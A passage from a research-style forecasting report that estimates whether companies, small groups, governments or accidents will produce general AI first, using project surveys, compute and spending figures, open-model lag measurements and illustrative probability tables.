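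The advantage disappears if the work includes an indivisible step, such as a training run that costs more than any of the groups can raise. Each group's hazard is then zero, whatever the value of λ.

### Counting the projects

The small-group view depends on there being many groups. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 active projects openly pursuing AGI, defined loosely as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. For the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) widened the search to include Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers publish code. They found 72 active projects, as well as 25 that Baum had missed in 2017.

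| Type of institution | 2017, first count | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Listed company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

A few projects belong to two types, so the columns add up to more than the number of projects. The 2020 count includes more than three times as many private companies as the first count, mostly because of better searching. The corrected figures show seven more private companies and six fewer universities in three years. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall at universities mainly to project leaders who left, often for other AI work. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee, for example, went to industry, and Stuart Shapiro of the State University of New York at Buffalo retired.

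These counts show that many small groups existed but don't show which projects were ahead. A team of five counts as much as DeepMind, although the largest projects had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Size alone would have suggested that universities were doing well, since two of the four largest projects in 2020 were academic brain simulations in Lausanne. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The counts also leave out work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, unless a project said it was aiming for AGI. Anthropic isn't in the tables because it did not exist until 2021.

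### Who builds the leading models

Counting finished systems gives a very different result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies built 87, universities and companies built five together, a university built one alone, and two came from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI built 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

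Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, based on whether each one advances the state of the art, is historically important or is widely cited. Some useful academic work will never be listed, and a notable model isn't necessarily a step towards general AI. But industry models also have the highest training compute, which is the amount of computation used to build a model.

Universities had a part in 15 of the 72 projects (21%) in the 2020 count. On the 2025 list, they built about 1% of the models alone and 6% including joint work. The 2025 figures are a better guide to who will build general AI first, because they measure results instead of intentions. They are still imperfect, since a university could contribute the decisive idea without building a notable model.

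### Why companies pulled ahead

The most obvious cause is the cost of computing. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a university's capacity stayed the same for three years, its share of the total would fall by a factor of 36. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, so customers who can commit money years ahead can get them more easily.

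Anthropic, for example, expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing from SpaceX's AI division alone once the full capacity is available in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, a $10 million research grant would pay for less than two and a half hours. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's total purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The total overstates the cost of research, because a good part of it will go to serving customers instead of training new models, but no university could pay even a small fraction of it.

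Spending on this scale also helps explain why companies can outbid universities for staff. A researcher who got 0.1% more out of $70.7 billion worth of computing would save the company about $71 million in a year, while the same improvement would save a university with a $10 million computing budget only $10,000. Researchers who want to test ideas on the largest machines have a reason to leave a university even if the salary is the same.

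Data used to give companies less of an advantage, because anyone could collect text from the web. Stanford HAI cites projections that developers could exhaust that supply between 2026 and 2032. Companies also have millions of users to learn from, which university laboratories don't. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that firms with closed models could train them directly on users' feedback, and calls this the first clear technical area in which such firms could dominate.

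Careful methods can partly make up for a lack of scale. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that it achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because its builders chose and cleaned their data well. But matching an existing system is easier than building the first of its kind, and the leading companies can use the same techniques on their larger computers.

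Companies also earn money from their AI work in a way that they didn't in 2009. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested in 2020 that growth in company projects might be a sign of "profit-R&D synergy", meaning that long-term work towards AGI also makes money in the short term. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company in that position sells each model to pay for the next one, while a university has to find a funder.

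A small group that starts to succeed is therefore likely to turn into a company. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed OpenAI as both a non-profit and a private company in 2020. Anthropic started in 2021, and the price range for its shares in November 2026 implied a value of up to $1.02 trillion. Even if Yudkowsky was right that a few bright people would make the difference, "company" would still be the correct answer to the Less Wrong reader's question. Anyone at a university who found the missing theory today would need expensive computers to test it, and the quickest way to get them would be to raise money from investors.

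### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, the company said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. An earlier version of the prospectus had said only that the company might meet the threshold imminently.

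The previous day, Anthropic had said in a safety report that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements don't conflict, because the safety report assessed one model and the amendment concerned the company's future research. The November announcement is therefore partly a forecast by an interested party and not a measurement, but it agrees with METR's estimate, published five days earlier, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

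Neither statement means that AI can do the research alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to METR's study, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work could soon play a larger role, and that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

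This kind of acceleration puts universities at a greater disadvantage than the cost of computers does. If AI helps with research in proportion to how good it is and how much of it one can run, the organisations with the best models and the most computing gain most from it, which extends their lead. Academics can pay to use the public models, but Anthropic's staff were using better ones that the company hadn't released.

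### How far behind are the open models?

The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes its weights (the parameters set by training), so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and run it or train it further. Universities and small groups can therefore build on work that cost somebody else billions. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how far these models trail the best closed models available to the public. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he takes an open model's score on a fixed set of benchmarks and looks for the earliest public closed model that scored at least as well.

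On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its model, and it grew by another 29 because no better open model came out, so its size depends partly on when one measures it. For other leading open models, the gap at release has mostly been between two and six months.

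Other measurements give longer gaps. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a July 2026 estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the test data are public, but eight to ten when they are private. Developers can train on public tests or tune their models to them, so the private figure is probably closer to the gap on unfamiliar work. The three-month estimate may be too low for the same reason, which would put small groups further behind.

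The leaders have also been moving faster. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put Moonshot's earlier model at least four and probably six months behind, and added that the gap was shorter than before but "the months are denser now". METR's figure for Anthropic is 1.9 times the old pace, at which three months bring almost as much progress as six months did before. A gap can therefore halve in months while the difference in ability stays about the same.

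Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The gap equals 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and the open models were gaining 0.075 of a doubling a month. If both rates held, the open models would draw level in about eleven months and then move ahead.

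That extrapolation is doubtful because copying gets harder as the leader gets closer. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 came partly from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, in this case Claude's. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but overtaking the leader requires another source of progress. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks.

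### What a small group can do with released weights

None of the leading open models in these comparisons comes from a university. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon are all companies, so the three-month gap is between companies' models. We can use it to estimate when a university could obtain a model of a given strength, but it is little help in estimating how soon a university could have built that model.

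A group that can download such a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Further training usually needs even more hardware. Companies also rarely publish the instructions others would need to repeat their work. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, Stanford HAI counts 80 whose developers kept the training code private and only four with open-source code.

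Released weights could still let a small group build general AI first, if the last step is an idea that needs little computing. The group could add the idea to a company's model and skip years of expensive preparation. It would then be the developer, even though the company had done most of the work.

The value of this head start depends on how fast the companies are moving. Suppose that the companies have a constant hazard c, that small groups have a hazard s once they can download a strong enough model, and that they get the model L years after the companies do. Small groups can be first only if the companies haven't finished during the delay:

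P(small group first) = e^(−cL) × s / (s + c)

With invented hazards, and s fixed at 0.1 a year, the formula gives these chances:

| Companies' hazard | No delay | 3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 16.7% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 a year | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

A three-month delay in access takes away only about an eighth of the small groups' chance if the companies still need a couple of years on average, but nearly two-thirds if they need about three months. A short delay therefore leaves small groups with more of their chance when general AI is further off.

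The last column allows for models that companies use internally before releasing them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one model in July and two more by October, and hadn't released any of them when METR's study came out on 5 November. The July model had by then gone unreleased for nearly four months, which adds to the public gap. Raschka's comparison can't include such models, because outsiders have no scores for them.

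Published weights are also practically impossible to recall. If governments stopped every company from training larger models, small groups would keep the open models they already had. Their hazard would probably fall, because no better models would arrive, but it wouldn't return to what it was before companies began releasing open models.

### Do company insiders know better?

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that leaders of the top AI companies were predicting general AI in two to five years. It reports that, as of January 2025, they gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2026, while published AI researchers, as of 2023, gave the same chance by about 2032. The review says the leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but that only people with high hopes for AI are likely to end up running such companies, and that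 they have reason to exaggerate to raise money.

That reason is especially strong now. The amendment in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold also set a price range for its shares, and the sale could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and existing shareholders. Investors may well pay more for a company whose products are about to improve themselves. However, shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus. This discourages companies from making false claims, but it also encourages them to disclose every risk early, including ones that may never materialise.

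One way to test whether insiders' views reflect their information or their interests is to give the same information to people who don't share those interests. METR's study came close to doing this, since its researchers hadn't expected the acceleration they found. If the insiders' views had been mainly salesmanship, outsiders should have found the data less impressive. thezvi notes that people inside the companies had been warning publicly for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines, and was surprised that METR's result surprised so many readers.

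Anthropic's published figures were no higher than METR's. In a safety report on another model, published about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A company trying to impress investors could have published a higher number.

METR's study is an imperfect test. Anthropic invited the researchers and redacted much of their evidence, which McCandlish said was commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. The study covered only one company, and it was about the recent pace of research, which insiders can observe. A date for general AI also depends on how much work remains, and an engineer at Anthropic may have no advantage over a professor in estimating that, because nobody can observe it.

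Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that general AI is less than five years away. If company leaders would say so 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it isn't, hearing them say it should raise the reader's estimate only to 37%. If outside evaluators would report a strong acceleration 80% of the time when general AI is that close and 20% of the time when it isn't, their report should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a forecast from somebody who would have made it anyway should change the estimate only slightly. METR's findings should change it more, though probably less than in this example, because research can speed up well before general AI is near.

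### Dates for the two routes

A company is much more likely than a university or small group to build general AI first. Metaculus users gave universities a 4% chance, and later evidence gives little reason to raise that for the next few years. As in Hana's forecast, small groups should have a better chance the later general AI arrives, because a long delay would suggest that today's expensive methods were missing something.

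The table gives rough numbers for this, excluding governments and accidents. The overall dates are a compromise between the AI Futures Project's forecast and Ege Erdil's later one, and the shares are a judgement. "Small group" includes universities, small non-profit laboratories and volunteer projects, but not start-ups.

| Arrival of general AI | Chance | Share for small groups | Share for companies |
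|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 40% | 1% | 99% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 4% | 96% |
| After 2040 or never | 30% | 12% | 88% |

On these figures, if general AI is ever built, there is about a 95% chance that a company builds it first and about a 5% chance that a small group does. The following dates assume that the chances are spread evenly within each period. If a company is first, the chance that it has built general AI reaches 10% in late 2027 and 50% in 2033. If a small group is first, the chance reaches 10% around the end of 2031 and 50% after 2040.

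The 12% share is the least certain and has the largest effect on the small groups' total. Raising it to 30%, as someone who shared Yudkowsky's view in 2011 might, would double the groups' overall chance to nearly 11% but leave their chance of being first by 2030 at 0.4%.

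## Military and government projects

In 2009, Yudkowsky took the military seriously as a possible developer of general AI because it had clever staff and plenty of computing power. Those reasons now apply more strongly to companies, so a government that wants to be first to have general AI has to compete with them or use them. It could run a secret project or start a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. It could also take over company laboratories, direct their work, or buy what companies make, which would leave the companies as the developers.

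### Official plans that name AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 instead required the defence department to set up a steering committee on AGI, a plan described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and it must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* lists its tasks, which include analysing timelines for AGI and rivals' progress towards it.

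The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, looks more like a crash programme. Officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and 278 projects, chosen by the Department of Energy from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Huxiu notes that the aim isn't to train a bigger chatbot. The projects apply AI to subjects such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing, so the Genesis Mission isn't an attempt at general AI by the definition used here.

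The US government's use of the term "super intelligence" has become a poor guide to what it intends to build. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House declares that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence". But in September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces the term "AI" with "super intelligence" in government documents (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). A Pentagon plan for "super intelligence" may therefore describe ordinary AI, such as software that sorts invoices. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

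In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake the ambitions in Beijing's policy documents for achievements. Chips and data centres are better evidence of what China could do.

### A crash programme

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how much computing the US government could gather if it pooled companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

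Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extending the trend in American purchases of Nvidia chips gives a similar figure, about 3 × 10²⁹ operations on the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4 and 500 times as many as for the largest model when they wrote.

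Chips would run short before electricity did. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could get that much power, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could legally put its own orders first.

At the ordinary growth rate of about fourfold a year, a 500-fold increase takes 4.5 years, so companies would reach the programme's size in the second half of 2029, about two years after the government. Pooling the chips without spending more would make the largest project four or five times as big, equivalent to about one year of ordinary growth.

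Nobody started this programme in 2025, and it would now have lost most of its advantage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. The Manhattan Project paid for factories that nobody else was building, whereas a government entering AI today would bid against companies for the same chips. Gibbons (2026) objects more broadly in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

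A government could still pool chips that belong to rival companies, which no company can do. This advantage also shrinks as the leading companies grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected each of the two or three largest companies to hold 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in early 2025, and China to hold about 12% throughout. A hypothetical project with all the computing power outside China would have had about twelve times as much as a leading company in 2025, but only five times as much at the end of 2027. At fourfold growth a year, the time gained by pooling falls from 1.8 years to 1.2.

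New hardware takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of two years for one very large data centre in Texas, four to five years for another that Meta is building, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. The Metaculus median for the launch of a US crash programme was February 2028. Data centres ordered then would open between 2030 and 2033. Until they opened, the programme would have to rely on chips taken from companies.

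Two years of extra computing power would bring general AI only about one year sooner if computing accounts for half of all progress and the other half continues as before. Berg and Ho add that developers have to run experiments at intermediate sizes before they risk a huge run, and these experiments take time whatever the budget. Some AGI researchers already doubted in 2009 that massive funding would help much.

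### A secret project

A state that wanted to keep its project secret would have to acquire the same chips and electricity without anybody noticing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can find out without the owner's help, although it isn't a secret site.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow the site from land clearing in October 2023 to the first working building in June 2025 and the third in August 2026. The site now holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the analysts counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. They then used Huawei's sales figures to help work out the number of chips, and checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators.

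Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger's chips worked at 40% of their top speed, the rate Berg and Ho assume, they could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. This is only slightly more than the estimate for training Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025.

The Chinese government could combine computing power from many sites. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, about four times that of Colossus 2. About a million of these are in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent, so a secret project could hardly commandeer them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI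 alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. If that is right, a national project that pooled all of the industry's computing power would start with about as much as OpenAI has.

Electricity isn't the obstacle. According to Xataka, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity, and the gap between the United States and China will narrow but not close this decade. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

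Chinese models are better than the country's chips would suggest, which is the best argument against dismissing China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has sixteen times as much computing power for training, equal to a two-year lead if computing power grows fourfold a year, but it finds Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind. It attributes much of the smaller gap in models to distillation, which works only while somebody else has a stronger model to copy. Companies also built the Chinese models, so the models are little evidence of what the government or military could build alone.

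A secret project could bring forward the arrival of general AI only if it found a method that needed far fewer resources than the AI companies' methods do. Otherwise it would need years of building to reach the companies' present scale, and by then they would have advanced further. Stealing a nearly finished model would be much quicker, but it would mostly change who finished first.

### Taking over a laboratory

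A government could in principle have a leading project within weeks by taking over a company laboratory, which would already have the chips, staff and half-trained models. In February 2026 the US government threatened something like this. It wanted Anthropic to accept terms for military use of its models, and the company refused to drop its conditions about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* quotes a Washington Post report that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force Anthropic to share its technology.

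Commentators disagree about what that law would permit. The UnPopulist describes it as a way to gain control of firms and their products. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reads it more narrowly, saying a president can make a company accept paid government contracts and fulfil them first, but can't normally seize the company or dictate how it designs its products. No president has used the law in this way on advanced AI, and an attempt would almost certainly end up in court. On the narrower reading, Anthropic would still be the developer and decide what to train.

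Trump eventually told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, instead of having the government acquire the company. The government has also considered buying shares in AI companies. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports preliminary talks between officials and the companies in June. A minority stake would leave a company's management in charge, but a controlling stake might not.

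In *Situational Awareness: IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the mood in Washington would turn sombre "somewhere around 26/27 or so" and that the national security state would become heavily involved in building AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about computing power and military importance believable, but denies that a state takeover follows from them. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AGI might be better as a government project, but that this "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

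A government takeover of one laboratory does not speed up its work, and it delays general AI if researchers resign or lawyers stop the work for a few months.

### One Western project or several

Merging the laboratories is the form of government takeover that could bring the date forward. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, sets out the arguments for and against. A single project would have all the Western companies' chips and no Western rivals to race against, and it could use the government's best security against theft. But it would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer teams trying different things might reduce innovation. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan, where most of the chips come from.

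Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether a merger would speed the United States up or slow it down overall. They lean against one because it would put too much power in one place. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to notice its managers abusing it, and any checks on it would be policies that a government could drop.

They also deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but if the revenue from general AI is more than twice the cost of training it, two companies can split the market and both profit. Competition law also works against a monopoly. A government that worries about security can use contracts and partnerships without owning anything.

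A merger could bring the date forward or push it back, depending on how much work is left. Suppose, using invented figures, that it halts progress for six months while officials combine the teams, and then makes progress 1.25 times as fast. The merger would bring the date forward only if more than two and a half years of work remained at the original pace.

| Time left without a merger | Time left with a merger | Effect on the date |
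|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 years | about 4 months later |
| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | none |
| 10 years | 8.5 years | 18 months earlier |

A government that merged the laboratories because it thought general AI was a year away would delay its arrival. A merger would probably delay general AI if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, but could bring it sooner if Erdil's are.

### Buying instead of building

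Armed forces have so far mostly bought general-purpose AI rather than built it. The clearest case is Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, which Palantir supplies. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Maven was apparently running Anthropic's Claude during the first strikes of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Trump had just told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The US military probably would not have relied on a model from a company in open dispute with the government if it had an equally good one of its own.

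Other purchases fit the same pattern. Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* reports Pentagon agreements to use AI from seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic, in secret work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, said in September that up to two million people a week were using its GenAI.mil platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI in the whole department before. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley wanted to "harness" the companies' commercial dominance, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't plan to overtake them. It could still have a secret project of its own, but buying AI removes one of the strongest reasons for having one.

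Military contracts with AI companies can start within months, but they hardly affect when general AI might arrive. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Such contracts also don't give the military control. According to SoylentNews, Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered "No" when asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI, and added, "We control which models we deploy."

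### How governments could delay the date

Governments may have more power to delay general AI than to build it, but the US government has so far been reluctant to use that power. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord, which six technology companies signed, is voluntary and has no penalties. An order from June invites but does not require developers to submit their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release. Buntz reports that Trump dropped a version with a 90-day window after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

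A review before release happens after the developer has built the model. Even a compulsory review, or a blocked release, would therefore delay general AI only under a definition like the LEAP panel's, which requires the system to be on sale. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic that regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The company could still use a blocked model to build the next one, unless the law also forbade that.

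In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments should be able to block risky training, and that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If general AI is four such models away and each takes six months to build, the three waits between them would add six to nine months to the two years of building. The delay would be shorter if engineers kept working with the older model during the waits.

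In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. Trump has rejected such concerns. Sanders has also called on Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, to negotiate an international pause, because a pause in one country would let others catch up.

Amodei's original essay, which Qian quotes, argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If that lead is 6.5 months, an American pause of two years would seem to hand the first general AI to a Chinese developer. The pause could delay that AI by much more than 6.5 months, because Chinese companies have kept so close partly by copying American models and would probably slow down too without newer ones to copy.

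Qian doubts that Washington would ever consider its lead large enough. She asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

Forecasters should give possible bans some weight, since most of the models' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work. The compromise forecast for companies and small groups put the chance of general AI at 40% by the end of 2030, including 10% by the end of 2027. Suppose there is also a 15% chance of a worldwide ban that starts in January 2028, lasts at least three years and works perfectly. The chance of general AI by the end of 2030 then falls to 85% of 40% plus 15% of 10%, or 35.5%. If the chance of a ban were 50%, it would fall to 25%.

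### Secrecy and the dates for this route

No outside evaluator will do for a secret military project what METR did for Anthropic. Even the Pentagon's committee may not publish its best evidence. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, an earlier Senate bill would have required an unclassified report but allowed a classified annex.

The lack of visible signs is much stronger evidence against a large secret project than against a small one. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that a serious secret project exists. If it would need millions of chips, outsiders might have an 80% chance of noticing it, and having seen no sign of one lowers the estimate to about 2%. If a few thousand chips were enough, they might have only a 20% chance of noticing, and the estimate falls only to about 8%. Satellites also can't show what the chips in a known data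 centre are doing, so a government could turn over a commercial site to a secret project without any new construction for them to detect.

Even China's total number of chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one from the supply of chips and one from the demand for them. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of this figure only to within a factor of ten, because of smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Compute that grows fourfold a year takes 1.7 years to grow tenfold, so an outsider's estimate of when a Chinese national project could reach a given size could be 1.7 years too early or too late, even if the outsider knew the project existed.

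The overall forecast used to date the company route can also give rough dates for the government route. If general AI arrives in the 2030s, governments will have had time to organise a project or take one over, so a 20% chance that a government builds it first seems reasonable. After 2040 the chance might be 25%. Before 2031 it should be much smaller, perhaps 5%, because it depends mainly on a late takeover or a project that nobody knows about. The table shows how the dates change if that 5% estimate is wrong. Its dates apply if a government is eventually the first to build general AI.

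| Governments' share of arrivals by the end of 2030 | Chance that a government is ever first | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2032 | after 2040 |
| 5% | 16% | early 2030 | 2040 |
| 15% | 20% | 2028 | 2037 |

The chance that a government is ever first changes little, but the 10% date moves by more than four years. The 5% in the middle row is a guess, and an outsider who picked 1% or 15% would be hard to refute. Another study like METR's could narrow the range for companies within months, but forecasters should give a wider range for governments and expect it to stay wide.

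## General AI that nobody set out to build

A secret project is hard to date because its owners hide it, and general AI that came about by accident could be hard to date because there might be nobody who knew about it. Yudkowsky ranked this route last in 2009 because he thought people who try to make something happen will usually succeed before it happens by itself. Whether he was right depends on what counts as an accident, since people use the word for several different kinds of event.

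### What would count as an accident

In the simplest case, a team builds software for one job, such as settling insurance claims, and finds that the software can do nearly every other job too. A respondent to the 2011 Oxford survey had this in mind when listing a narrow AI project under "other".

An accident can also happen during a training run, when a system trained on one task picks up abilities its developers never planned. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some researchers call any such ability "emergent", including analogical and legal reasoning. This can happen even at a company that is pursuing general AI, because the training task is still narrow.

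The idea that intelligence might arise from a network goes back at least to 1993. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, published that year, lists it among the ways to superhuman intelligence, suggesting that large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern version, "patchwork AGI", in which many AI agents, none of them general, become general collectively by passing work to one another. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) imagines something similar inside a government, where AI systems for military planning, economic planning and surveillance analysis slowly become more autonomous. Turchin was writing about AI that could cause a global catastrophe, which need not be general.

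Finally, a developer that wants general AI may build it without noticing. That still counts as building it on purpose under the rule given at the start of this report.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) addresses the different question of how AI systems become dangerous. It describes eight pathways, classified by when the system became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause (someone's intention, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself). *The AI risk repository* (2024) used this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

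Most of the mistakes Yampolskiy lists are made by people who meant to build an AI and got its goals wrong. If a company builds general AI deliberately but makes it non-Friendly by accident, its arrival date falls under the company route. Only one of his pathways is mainly about an AI that nobody designed. In that pathway, people might obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from extraterrestrials or a random search through possible minds. Yampolskiy thought it far more likely that somebody would design or evolve an advanced AI directly.

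### Language models as the test case

Language models are the closest thing so far to accidental general AI. Developers trained them to predict text and found that the larger ones could also translate from a few examples, reason in several steps and write specialised code, although nobody had built components for these abilities.

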